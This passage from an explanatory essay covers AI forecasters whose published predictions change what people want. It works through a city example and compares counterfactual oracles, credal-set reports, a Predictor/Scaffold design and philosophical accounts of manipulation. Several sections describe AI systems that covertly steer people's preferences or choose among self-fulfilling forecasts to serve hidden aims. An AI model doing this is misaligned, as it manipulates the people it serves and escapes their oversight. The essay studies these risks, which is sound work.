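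These invented cases prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Part of the difficulty also arises because the model's reward functions score steps but cannot directly score changes from one state of mind to another. If Bob could say that he never wants a machine to change his politics, and Diana that she is happy for one to change her mood, the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences, but these would help only if the AI could not change them too.

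Making an AI plan less far ahead does not reliably remove its incentive to influence people. A system optimised only for the next click will still show clickbait, without accounting for the user's later disillusionment. But planning further ahead can also lead an AI to change people. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two possible states of mind and a permanent change between them. They prove that an AI maximising real-time reward will always change the person, given enough steps, if the average reward it can earn afterwards is higher than any it could earn by leaving the person as they were.

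They also compare these notions with how developers train systems now. A recommender that maximises clicks over time resembles the real-time notion, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Ordinary RLHF resembles the final one, because people rate an answer after reading it, which rewards a chatbot for persuading them as they read.

### The city under these rules

Carroll and colleagues think their model could describe a whole society if collective preferences replaced one person's. Two of their cautious rules then give odd results in the city.

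The constrained rule forbids the AI to move preferences away from where they would have gone on their own, which is 0.30 support. All three correct announcements break this rule. The AI can comply only by staying silent or by announcing 0.4. Since g(0.4) = 0.30, that announcement results in support of 0.30, so it is false by ten percentage points.

ParetoUD excludes the 0.8 forecast because a ban would be a loss under some of the preferences that residents could have. It allows the 0.2 forecast, which leaves the cars where they would have been anyway. But if the baseline had been 0.70, the council would have banned cars without any forecast, and the same rule would have excluded 0.2 and allowed 0.8. The rule preserves whatever would have happened without a forecast, which is a reasonable default for an AI that nobody has authorised to change the city, but it doesn't show that residents are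 better off with cars.

### Replies and successors

*Constructive Alignment* takes up the problem where Carroll and colleagues left it, and objects that ParetoUD would recommend doing nothing in most real situations. It argues that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences, so designers should set limits on the influence. The AI would maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

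- *inner coherence*: the AI should not set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term goals and values;
- *reflective endorsement*: at the end, she should not regret how things went;
- *bounded influence*: her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone;
- *epistemic integrity*: her factual beliefs should not become less accurate;
- *empowerment*: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

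Reflective endorsement does not distinguish between announcing 0.2 and announcing 0.8, because it uses final preferences and 80 per cent of residents would approve either way. Carroll and colleagues' final notion has the same weakness. Under bounded influence, a limit between ten and fifty points would allow only the 0.2 announcement, which moves support ten points from the baseline, while 0.8 moves it fifty. Epistemic integrity favours a correct announcement over silence, because residents who hear nothing expect too much support.

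So the constraints do produce a verdict, but whoever sets the limit largely determines it. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the limits and the baseline for others to choose, and suggests, for example, that an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. It also concedes that the natural course of events is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

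To make that decision, we need to know why people changed, and we can't tell from their choices alone. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. An AI should follow their earlier judgements if they were getting tired, but the later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The data fit both explanations, and Keswani and colleagues think researchers will have to ask people for their reasons. An auditor in the city would face the same problem with the driver, who may have come to enjoy a quiet street or may have just given in.

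### Aiming AI at the values people are going to have

If serving present values risks freezing them, an AI might instead serve the values it expects people to develop. The test of language models on the General Social Survey, described earlier, was part of such a proposal, which treats alignment partly as a problem of predicting how people's values would change if they were richer and better informed. The appeal is clear to anyone who thinks that moral views have improved since their grandparents' time and expects their own grandchildren to see a similar improvement over today's views.

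Under the proposal, forecasts of values should inform democratic debate alongside present preferences and philosophical argument, but should not be used to overrule what people now choose, because that would be paternalistic. This limit is necessary even if the forecasts are perfect, since predicting that people will hold a value does not show that they should. An accurate forecaster in Germany in 1928 would have predicted a steep rise in support for the Nazi party, but that would have been no reason to start serving it.

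A further difficulty arises if the forecast affects the values. Suppose the city's AI announces 0.8 and then does all its other work for the council, such as helping to plan bus routes and drafting parking rules, on behalf of a city that wants no cars. Five years later, 80 per cent of residents want the cars gone, and an inspector who compares the AI's target with the residents' values finds a perfect match. The inspector would also have found a perfect match if the AI had announced 0.2 and planned more car parks. Being aligned with forecast values means only that p = g(p). This equation has three solutions for the city, so a match doesn't show that the AI chose the right one.

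Influence also makes bad forecasts look better. Suppose that when an AI acts on a forecast of p, it moves support a fraction k of the way from g(p), where support would otherwise have ended up, towards p. Support is then (1 − k)g(p) + kp, and the error shrinks from g(p) − p to (1 − k)(g(p) − p). For example, suppose 30 per cent of a city's residents would want a car-free centre whatever forecast the AI published. A forecast of 70 per cent would be wrong by 40 points. If the AI's other work moves support three quarters of the way towards its forecast, support reaches 60 per cent and the error is only ten points. As k approaches one, the error of every forecast approaches zero, so a good record could mean that the AI understands people or that it has a great deal of power over them.

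An AI can also make its predictions come true by pulling people back towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model people whose personal assistants learn their values and pull them towards what the assistants have learned. Meanwhile, conditions change, and so do the values that would serve people best. In a simplified version without social influence or chance, if the most suitable values move by one point a year and people close a fifth of the gap between their own values and those each year, they stay five points behind. If an assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture of the user and the user's actual values each year, while pulling the user three tenths of the way back towards that picture, the user ends up 20 points behind.

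The user may never notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, and it can agree with them closely while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment of a fixed strength risks locking values in, and that assistants should adapt. An assistant that learned its user's values completely each year would leave the user only 6.5 points behind. But an assistant could learn faster and still not know which of the changes it observes it caused.

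To find that out, someone would have to compare people who use the AI with similar people who do not. The city's AI could then aim at the values of residents who had never heard its forecasts. This applies Carroll and colleagues' notion of natural shifts, but with a real comparison group instead of an imagined one. It keeps the forecasts from shaping the preferences used to judge them, but only while such residents exist. Once everyone's assistant acts on the same forecast and everyone's neighbours have read it, the AI would have to predict what an unexposed group would value.

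## Rules for choosing among fixed points

One rule is to announce a prediction of what people would want if they had never heard a forecast, which avoids choosing among 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Other rules select one of those three values, and some call for publishing several figures or none. These rules give the following results in the city.

| Rule | What the AI publishes | Share five years later |
|---|---|---|
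| Forecast as if nobody will read it | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Correct the forecast repeatedly from the baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Take the correct forecast with the best score | 0.20 or 0.80 (a tie) | as announced |
| Take the correct forecast that does the least harm | depends on who estimates the harm | as announced |
| Let residents choose a correct forecast | depends on the vote | as announced, if they still believe it |
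| Publish every correct forecast | 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 | depends on how residents read the list |
| Say nothing | nothing | 0.30 |
| Report the smallest self-consistent interval | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.25, if residents act on it |
| Report the even-handed interval | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

An AI meant to ignore its own influence needs a way to learn what happens without that influence. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which learns this from forecasts that nobody sees.

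1. The oracle submits a forecast, and a random draw then decides whether to erase it. Erasure is rare, say one time in ten.
2. If the draw erases the forecast, residents never see it. An automated system keeps a copy, waits five years and scores it against the result with a proper scoring rule.
3. If the draw spares the forecast, the oracle gets a score of zero whatever it submitted. Its operators shut it down, and only then do they publish the forecast.

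The oracle's forecast affects its score only when nobody reads the forecast, and an unread forecast cannot affect the city. The oracle therefore scores best by forecasting 0.30, the share that follows an erasure. The false forecasts of 0 and 1, which scored best when residents read them, now score worse than 0.30.

This rule always gives a single answer, even for someone like Holmes, and the AI needs to know only the baseline, not the whole reaction function. It also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. In the intensive care unit, a counterfactual oracle would give the 90 per cent forecast that gets the patient extra care.

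The same property is a defect for anyone who wants to know what will actually happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a forecast was public, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on those investors read. The correct public forecast for that company was 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

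Heitzig objects that the premise of such forecasts is false once somebody reads them, which is a good reason not to present 0.30 as a forecast of the city's future. The objection is weaker if the AI labels the figure as the share that would have resulted without an announcement, since that statement stays true. Residents would then have to work out for themselves what will happen now that they have read it.

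The design is also slow to train, because the oracle learns only from erasures. If a city made one forecast every five years and erased one in ten, the oracle would get one training example every fifty years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning, so its operators can publish every forecast. The accuracy of the baseline then depends on the accuracy of that model.

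A second oracle can bring back the choice among fixed points, even if neither oracle gains anything by influencing people. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask another oracle a question whose answer has been erased, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Rival companies could create this problem unintentionally. Suppose two of them each sell the city a counterfactual oracle and make their draws separately. When a draw erases one forecast, residents almost always still read the other, so each oracle learns to predict the share that results when people read its rival's forecast. If the forecasts are p and q, then p = g(q) and q = g(p). In the city, this is possible only if p and q are both 0.2, both 0.5 or both 0.8. A shared draw that erased both forecasts together would prevent this.

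Another option is to ask a coarser question. The *low-bandwidth oracle*, also from Armstrong and O'Rourke, picks its answer from a short list, and people always read the answer. It suits questions whose best answer stays the same after publication. "Will a majority want a car-free centre?" is a bad question in the city, because both "yes" and "no" could come true. It would work at the slope of 0.14 from the poll experiment, because even a forecast of 100 per cent would raise support only from 30 to about 38 per cent, so the correct answer would be "no" whichever answer was published.

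### Correcting the forecast from the baseline

The AI can also start from the baseline, correct its forecast repeatedly in private, and publish only the final figure, 0.2. This forecast is correct, and the AI has nothing left to choose once it knows the baseline and the reaction function. But if the baseline were close to the unstable fixed point, a two-point error in estimating the baseline could change what 600,000 people want.

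The rule can also hurt the person who asks. The founder in Heitzig's example has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle tells her nothing. Repeatedly correcting the forecast from there gives 31 per cent, then 23 per cent, and eventually 10 per cent. An oracle that followed this rule would correctly tell her that she has a 10 per cent chance, but asking would have reduced her chance by three quarters.

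Somebody also has to choose the correction method beforehand. Averaging converges in markets where plain correction does not, but when there are several fixed points, the method can affect which one the AI reaches.

### The best score, or the least harm

Choosing the correct forecast with the best expected score rules out 0.5 but leaves 0.2 and 0.8 tied, as it does the founder's two stable forecasts, 0.1 and 0.9. A tie at least makes it clear that the rule gives no answer. When there is no tie, the rule selects the future whose forecast is farther from 0.5. If the city's upper fixed point were 0.81, its loss would be 0.154 instead of 0.16 and the AI would announce it, even though one extra percentage point of agreement is not a good reason to rebuild a city centre.

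A council might instead tell the AI to choose the correct forecast that leads to the least harm. Suppose the council measures harm by serious road injuries, and the AI expects 40 a year in the centre if cars stay and 15 if they go. The AI then announces 0.8. A shopkeepers' association might count bankruptcies instead, expect fewer of them if cars stay, and want the AI to announce 0.2. Both sets of figures could be accurate. A rule that maximised welfare would raise the same disagreement, as well as the question of whether to count people's earlier or later preferences.

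The founder's case is easier, since a welfare rule would give her 0.9, by far the best answer for her. But an oracle that follows such a rule chooses the future it rates most highly and then describes it, so it is no longer just a forecaster. If the AI also supplies the estimates of harm, a small error in them could switch the city from one fixed point to the other. Nobody would find out, because the city sees only the result of the announcement the AI made.

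### Letting residents decide

The AI could tell residents that 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would each come true if announced, and let them vote on which to announce. The residents, who have to live with the result, would then make the decision, and the AI would only calculate the forecasts. If 30 per cent of residents want a car-free centre today and everyone votes for the forecast that best suits their current preference, 0.2 wins.

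But people may not respond to a figure that has won a vote as they would to a forecast. Some residents would take 0.8 as a commitment by their neighbours and respond strongly, while others would take it as a campaign target and ignore it. If residents only half believed the figure, the announcement would be wrong. The vote also works as a poll, since residents would learn from a result of 70 to 30 what their neighbours want now. The AI would have to predict the reaction to the vote and the announcement together, and the three figures on the ballot might no longer be correct.

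An AI that published all three forecasts to leave the future open could produce an evenly divided city. Each forecast would come true if everyone expected it, but residents who see the list still have to form an expectation. If they take the average, they expect 0.5, and half of them come to want a car-free centre. The result is the same if half of them believe 0.2 and the other half believe 0.8. If residents ignored the list, support would be 0.30, which is not on it. If newspapers mostly printed the highest figure, their choice would act like the sunspot in Cass and Shell's model, an irrelevant signal that settles which expectation everyone holds.

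### Saying nothing

If the AI stays silent, the result is 0.30, and the AI neither makes a false statement nor picks a fixed point. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a system that uses silence as its fallback. (LawZero is an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.) Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the chance of a specified kind of harm if it answers and if it doesn't. If the difference is too large, it returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system puts the probability at 55 per cent but estimates a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so it withholds the answer.

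This works when withholding the forecast is the cautious choice. It isn't in the intensive care unit, because a patient without a forecast gets no extra care. In the city, withholding it leaves residents expecting too much support.

People can also learn from silence, as the hospital's staff did. If the AI stayed silent only when several forecasts would be correct, residents who knew this might conclude that a majority for the car-free centre was possible, and the share in favour would then no longer be 0.30. Someone else, such as a newspaper or a campaign, may also publish a forecast if the AI doesn't.

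### Reporting a set of figures

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a *credal set*, a set of probabilities instead of a single number, to remove the AI's choice while keeping the influence of forecasts. Defining when a set is correct requires extending the reaction function to sets. Let f(C) be the resulting share when the AI announces the set C. For a single figure, f({p}) = g(p), as before. For the empty set ∅, which represents refusing to answer, f(∅) is the baseline.

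Heitzig gives three reasons why it is too weak to require only that the result f(C) lie in the announced set C.

- No smallest set meets it. In the city {0.2} and {0.8} both do, but they have nothing in common, so the AI would again have to choose.
- It ignores what readers do with parts of the set. If residents react to a range as they would to its midpoint, announcing "20 to 60 per cent" leads to 30 per cent, which is in the range. But if they focus on the top figure, support rises to 70 per cent, which is outside it.
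- The set of all figures from 0 to 1 always meets it and tells nobody anything.

He therefore requires *strong self-consistency*:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any part of the set C that readers might adopt and act on. Every choice of C′ must lead to a result in C, and everything in C must be the result of some choice. C′ can be empty, because readers may ignore the report. So {0.2} is not strongly self-consistent, although 0.2 is a correct announcement, because the result is 0.30 if readers ignore it.

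A theorem by Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski shows that a smallest such set always exists. Let F(C) be the set of all results that parts of C can produce. The proof requires only that F(C) never shrinks when figures are added to C, which is true because adding figures only adds parts.

1. Take every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. There is at least one, since the set of all figures from 0 to 1 qualifies.
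2. Let M contain the figures that all these sets share.
3. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. As this holds for every such C, F(M) lies inside M.
4. Applying F again, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M). So F(M) is one of the sets in step 1, and M lies inside it.
5. M and F(M) lie inside each other, so they are equal and M is strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is among those in step 1, so M is the smallest.

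The AI reports M. If people ignore forecasts, M contains only the single correct figure.

This proof does not require continuity, so it covers cases where the 1954 theorem fails. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover if he hears nothing, and treats the report "0 or 1" as he would treat one half. The smallest self-consistent set is then {0, 1}, which is correct but does not help Moriarty. In the intensive care unit, if the staff act on the highest risk in the report, the smallest self-consistent set is {0.2, 0.9}. The conditional forecasts, with and without extra care, contain the same two figures but are more useful because they match each risk to a treatment.

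### From sets to intervals

The AI can build the smallest set step by step. It starts with the result of announcing nothing, 0.30, and adds the result of announcing 0.30, which is 0.25. It then adds the results of announcing any part of {0.25, 0.30}, and so on. If residents always act on the lowest figure in a report, the list is 0.30, 0.25, 0.225, 0.2125 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never including it. But if the AI announces the whole infinite list, residents who act on its low end will expect 0.2, and if they all do so, the result will be 0.2, which is not on the list. Heitzig fixes this by requiring sets to include the limits that their members approach.

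That still leaves a report full of gaps, so he also considers a version that allows only intervals. It has a simple answer under two conditions:

- g is continuous and never falls as the announced figure rises;
- announcing several figures never leads to a result outside the range of results that the individual figures would produce (the *no-overshoot* condition).

The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. The city's g meets the first condition. If residents also meet the second, the AI reports "20 to 30 per cent".

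The share will be between 0.20 and 0.25 if residents act on any figure in this range, and 0.30 if they ignore the report, so the report is correct either way. However, the range extends above 0.25 only because the method allows for residents ignoring the report.

Heitzig rejects extending the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable fixed point would be 0.9, but correcting the forecast from 0.6 leads down to 0.1. A report of "60 to 90 per cent" would be false if investors acted on the low end, because announcing 0.6 gives her a 54 per cent chance.

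The smallest interval contains only the fixed point on the baseline's side of the threshold. An even-handed variant uses the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every correct single forecast. For the city, this is the interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

The method extends to forecasts of several numbers. In the earlier example of a car-free centre and trams, repeatedly correcting the forecast (0.6, 0.5) led through four points and back to the start. If (0.6, 0.5) is the baseline and residents react to the centre of whatever region the AI announces, the report is the square with those four points as corners, which contains the correct forecast, (0.5, 0.5). Heitzig also shows that rounding each report outwards to a fixed grid, such as whole percentages, guarantees that the calculation ends after a limited number of steps.

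### What the founder hears

The startup example shows what these reports can do to the person who receives them. Heitzig assumes that the founder reacts to the midpoint m of a report but finds wide ranges unsettling, which pulls her chances towards the baseline of 0.4. For a report of width w,

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The smallest self-consistent set is awkward because it contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. The even-handed set is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Putting these reports into the formula gives her chances.

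| What the oracle reports | Her chance of success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| the smallest self-consistent set | 0.22 |
| the even-handed set | 0.41 |

The gaps in the answer arise because the method allows sets of any shape. Heitzig attributes them to a violation of the no-overshoot condition, but with these numbers the condition holds for every set between 0.1 and 0.4, and the smallest set lies within that range. The version restricted to intervals reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.4, and her chance is again 0.22.

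The rule under which the oracle says least nearly halves the founder's chances, while the even-handed rule barely changes them. Heitzig calls the choice between the two "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which is better. Designers would make that decision once, in public and before anyone asked a question, whereas an AI with discretion could decide each case differently. A fixed public rule answers his worry about hidden goals, but the founder might reasonably prefer a less neutral oracle that helped her more.

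### Separating prediction from selection

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the single number but move the choice of what to publish to a *Scaffold*, which is ordinary code that people can inspect. A separate *Predictor* estimates the probabilities.

The Predictor treats a published forecast as an *intervention*, something set from outside, rather than as evidence. An AI that treated its own upcoming announcement of 0.8 as evidence might infer that it had seen surveys in favour of a car-free centre, and so raise its estimate of what residents already want. When the Scaffold queries the Predictor about setting the announcement to 0.8, the Predictor predicts only what the announcement would cause. In the city, its answers give the reaction function (0.25 for an announcement of 0.30, 0.8 for 0.8, and so on). Each query has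 one answer, so the Predictor never has to choose a fixed point.

The Predictor's training must also ignore the consequences of its forecasts. It learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not reward it, or choose among versions of it, according to how its published forecasts turned out. This would forbid the company described earlier from testing forecasters in many cities and keeping those with the best records. Developers may add later results to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

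An example in Bengio and colleagues shows why accuracy alone is not enough to choose a forecast. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the probability that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a forecaster could keep pushing the number towards ten by announcing 75 per cent whenever it is below ten and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

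Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry condition, which requires that training be unaffected when some future outcomes are swapped for equally likely ones without changing the past. A Predictor that itself met the condition would have to treat up and down as mirror images, so it could not push towards ten from both sides. They acknowledge that it could still push towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

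The Scaffold looks for a figure q that meets a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate of y, the event, given the context x, and do(Q̃(y | x) = q) means that the Scaffold sets the published forecast to q. The constraint is the condition g(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function in place of the true one. When several forecasts meet the constraint, Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose by explicit, auditable criteria. They list calibration on past data, performance on fixed tests, how closely a candidate meets the constraint, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm.

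Most of these criteria cannot separate 0.2 from 0.8, because both meet the constraint exactly and come from the same Predictor, with the same calibration and test results. The remaining criterion is harm, which requires the designers to name an event H to avoid. Bengio and colleagues measure the effect of an announcement by how much it raises the log-odds of H, ln(P/(1 − P)), compared with silence. Suppose H is a death on the centre's roads in a given year. The Predictor puts its probability at 10 per cent after silence, 12 per cent after an announcement of 0.2 and 5 per cent after an announcement of 0.8. Announcing 0.2 therefore raises the log-odds by about 0.2. If the limit on the increase were 0.1, the Scaffold would withhold the forecast of 0.2 but could publish the forecast of 0.8.

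Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H open, calling it a difficult normative question. They add that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the check on what the system releases. But in the city example, that check determines which future occurs. If H were a wave of shop closures, the same code might publish 0.2.

The same check can miss a great deal when no forecast is correct. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold may then publish the figure that comes closest to meeting the constraint. In the intensive care unit, that figure is 70 per cent, and publishing it leaves the patient without extra care. Saying nothing would also leave the patient without extra care, so the forecast adds no harm and passes the check. A forecast of 90 per cent would bring the extra care but is further from meeting the constraint.

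Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, on the grounds that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that such patterns are rare and training gives no reason to favour them. This doesn't settle the city's choice either, because an AI can announce 0.8 instead of 0.2 without making any error.

### Who sets the baseline, and who reads the range

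Heitzig offers his construction as a criterion for the Scaffold that involves no judgement about harm. A range could also make the harm check more cautious. If the Predictor put the probability of harm between 5 and 30 per cent and the limit was 10 per cent, the system could refer the case to a person instead of deciding on a single estimate. But the Scaffold publishes one figure, so publishing a set would require a redesign. Both proposals also compare announcements with silence, but neither defines silence.

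In the city, silence leads to 0.30 because residents who hear nothing expect 40 per cent support. A campaign that raised this expectation to 51 per cent before the AI reported would move the baseline to 0.52, and the smallest interval would become 0.52 to 0.80. If the campaign raised it only to 49 per cent, the interval would be 0.20 to 0.48. Whoever shapes expectations beforehand can therefore have considerable power under a rule that gives the AI no discretion.

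Past forecasts also affect what residents expect when the AI announces nothing. If the AI announced 0.8 five years ago and was right, residents who hear no forecast this time may still expect 0.8. The share without a forecast would then be 0.8, and the smallest interval would shrink to that one figure. The method would give the city 0.8 again without showing that the figure came from an earlier choice. Designers could instead use the share that would have resulted if the city had never received a forecast, but nobody could measure that share after a few rounds of forecasting.

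How people read a range is just as uncertain. A strongly self-consistent range stays true even if readers narrow it down. If a newspaper turns "20 to 30 per cent" into "about a quarter", support will be 22.5 per cent, which is still in the range. The even-handed report of "20 to 80 per cent" would also stay true. But a headline of "up to 80 per cent" could lead to 80 per cent support, and one of "as few as 20 per cent" to 20 per cent, so an editor would be making the choice that the AI declined to make.

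If readers break the no-overshoot condition, the range may even turn out to be wrong. Shopkeepers who saw a range as wide as 20 to 80 per cent might put off investing, and support could then fall below 20 per cent, even though no single figure in the range would have pushed it that low.

To foresee this, the AI would need to know how people react to every set it might report. Heitzig takes these reactions as given and lists estimating them as an open problem, since only the report that an oracle actually makes can be compared with an outcome. The poll experiments described earlier measured reactions to single figures rather than sets. An AI that had to guess how people would react to reports it had not made would have some discretion after all, because those guesses would help determine which report it chose.

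## Whether choosing a fixed point is manipulation

The AI changes what 600,000 residents want by announcing 0.8 instead of 0.2. Either figure would come true, so an operator accused of steering the city could cite a perfect forecasting record in its defense.

It matters whether this counts as manipulation, because many philosophers think manipulation makes consent invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) traces the idea to medical ethics, where a patient's agreement to an operation may not count if the surgeon manipulated her into it. If the AI manipulated residents into wanting the cars gone, the council could not defend a ban by saying that four in five of them agreed. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the city is a hard case for most definitions because nobody lies to the residents or threatens them.

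### Influence that bypasses reason

Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and some conclude that it works by bypassing a person's reason, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. By this definition, a forecast is not manipulative, since residents read it and think about what it means for them. But a definition this strict would also exclude guilt trips and nagging, which leave people able to reason.

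Looser versions require only that the influence damages a person's reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. By this standard, the same announcement might manipulate some residents and not others.

The resident who would like a car-free centre only if the streets were busy can infer from a forecast of 0.8 that they will be. That is true and gives her a good reason to change her answer, but she had no such reason until the AI published the figure. Similarly, a host might tell each of fifty guests that the other forty-nine are coming. If they all believe it and come, each had a real reason to come, although the host created it.

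The driver who stops enjoying his trips into town gets no reason to change. His neighbours' expectations wear him down. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", and the driver's change of taste might be an example. But people have always picked up tastes from their neighbours, and after an announcement of 0.2 the driver would keep his taste for driving by the same process. So if absorbing a taste this way perverts how he forms preferences, it does so under either forecast.

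### What the residents do not know

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". The residents know that they have read a forecast, and many will know that forecasts can sway people, but they don't know that two other figures would also have come true. They couldn't easily find out, because the result will match whichever figure they read.

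It is less clear whether an AI manipulates people when it has no intention to hide. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them. If the operator wants the cars gone and presents 0.8 as a plain forecast, the definition fits. If the AI reached 0.8 only because its retraining happened to start above 0.5, there is no objective to hide, although residents know just as little and the same 600,000 people change their minds.

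Some kinds of manipulation also seem possible without hiding anything. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, nor do smokers who press a friend to join them. Philosophers who treat manipulation as a form of pressure have such cases in mind, and the forecast also exerts some pressure. A resident who likes to agree with his neighbours will find it harder to defend cars after reading that four in five of them will soon disagree with him. An announcement of 0.2 would put the same pressure on residents who want the cars gone.

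### Trickery without a false statement

In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* explains that these ideals are the ones the influencer accepts.

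On this account, whether a forecast is manipulative depends on the operator's private opinion. A tram builder who publishes 0.8 to sell trams, while thinking it foolish to want a car-free centre, manipulates residents because he is trying to give them a desire he considers faulty. A campaigner who publishes the same figure because she thinks residents ought to want a car-free centre is not manipulating them. An AI with no view about cars could hardly manipulate anyone's desires in this sense. Anne Barnhill's version uses objective ideals and adds that manipulation typically works against the person's interests. But applying it requires knowing which future is better for the residents, and the standards in the previous section disagree about that.

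The definition of manipulation is still disputed. Noggle now describes it as getting someone to make a mistake, which can include giving in to temptation. Shlomo Cohen denies that any strict definition is possible and thinks an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine. *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), a journal's announcements page, lists new papers by both. Cohen's comparison fits the city closely, because an AI that uses the reaction function to pick the input that gives the desired output treats the residents much as an engineer treats a machine.

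The residents may well end up with false beliefs, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far, because true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling him about real, recent crashes. A forecast of 80 per cent would normally suggest that the city is heading there anyway, and that another competent forecaster would say much the same. Both suggestions are false here, because support would be 30 per cent without a forecast, and an equally competent forecaster could have announced 20 per cent.

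If the operator relies on residents drawing these conclusions, the announcement is trickery even though the figure is correct. So the accounts disagree less than they seem to about an operator who has an aim and publishes a single figure without explanation. They disagree most when the AI has no aim or the residents know how the figure was chosen.

Choosing which facts to tell people can also be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which may lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste. A fact left off a label is still true, but in the city, announcing 0.8 makes 0.2 false. The AI therefore cannot publish all three forecasts as predictions to avoid choosing among them. It can only say that each would come true if announced and believed.

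### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Definitions of manipulation written for people are hard to apply to an AI because they often refer to what the manipulator wants or believes. Carroll and colleagues instead examine four features that a definition for AI systems might use.

The first is whether the system has an *incentive* to change people, meaning that changing them would raise its reward in training. An analyst can check by drawing the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and seeing whether any pass through the people. In the city example, one does, because the announcement changes what residents want and their answers determine the score. A counterfactual oracle has no such path, since only unread forecasts affect its score. Designers can also leave the path in place but train the system to ignore it, as with a stop-gradient. An incentive does not prove manipulation,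 because the system may never learn to act on it, and a system without one could still manipulate people by chance.

*Intent* is meant to separate such accidents from systematic steering. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They describe several ways to make this precise, and two of them give different answers in the city example. In Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's version, roughly, a system intends an action it took if it could have taken another and expected no alternative to be better. An AI scored against the citywide share expects 0.2 and 0.8 to score equally well, so it would count as intending 0.8 even if it broke the tie at random. Henry Ashton's version requires the system to foresee a result and benefit from it. The AI scores no better with 80 per cent support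 than with 20 per cent, so it arguably doesn't intend 80 per cent support.

A third approach, from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. This test alone would not identify a manipulative forecaster, because an honest one also has to adapt when people react differently. A better experiment would change the subject of the forecast but keep the numbers the same. In a second simulated city, 30 per cent of residents would want to *keep* the cars if they heard no forecast, and the reaction function would be the same as in the first city. A rule that uses only the numbers will announce the same figure in both cities. An AI that announces 0.8 for the car-free centre and 0.2 for the cars is choosing its forecast based on the subject, and it should be possible to identify who instructed it to do so.

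Carroll and colleagues think *covertness* is the feature that a definition of manipulation most likely needs. If people know that something is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it, they are open to persuasion, and if they know but don't agree, the influence is coercive. It is harder to settle what people have to know, since they might be unaware of how the system decides, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all. Asking people whether an AI changed their minds is unreliable because the question may prompt them to say yes.

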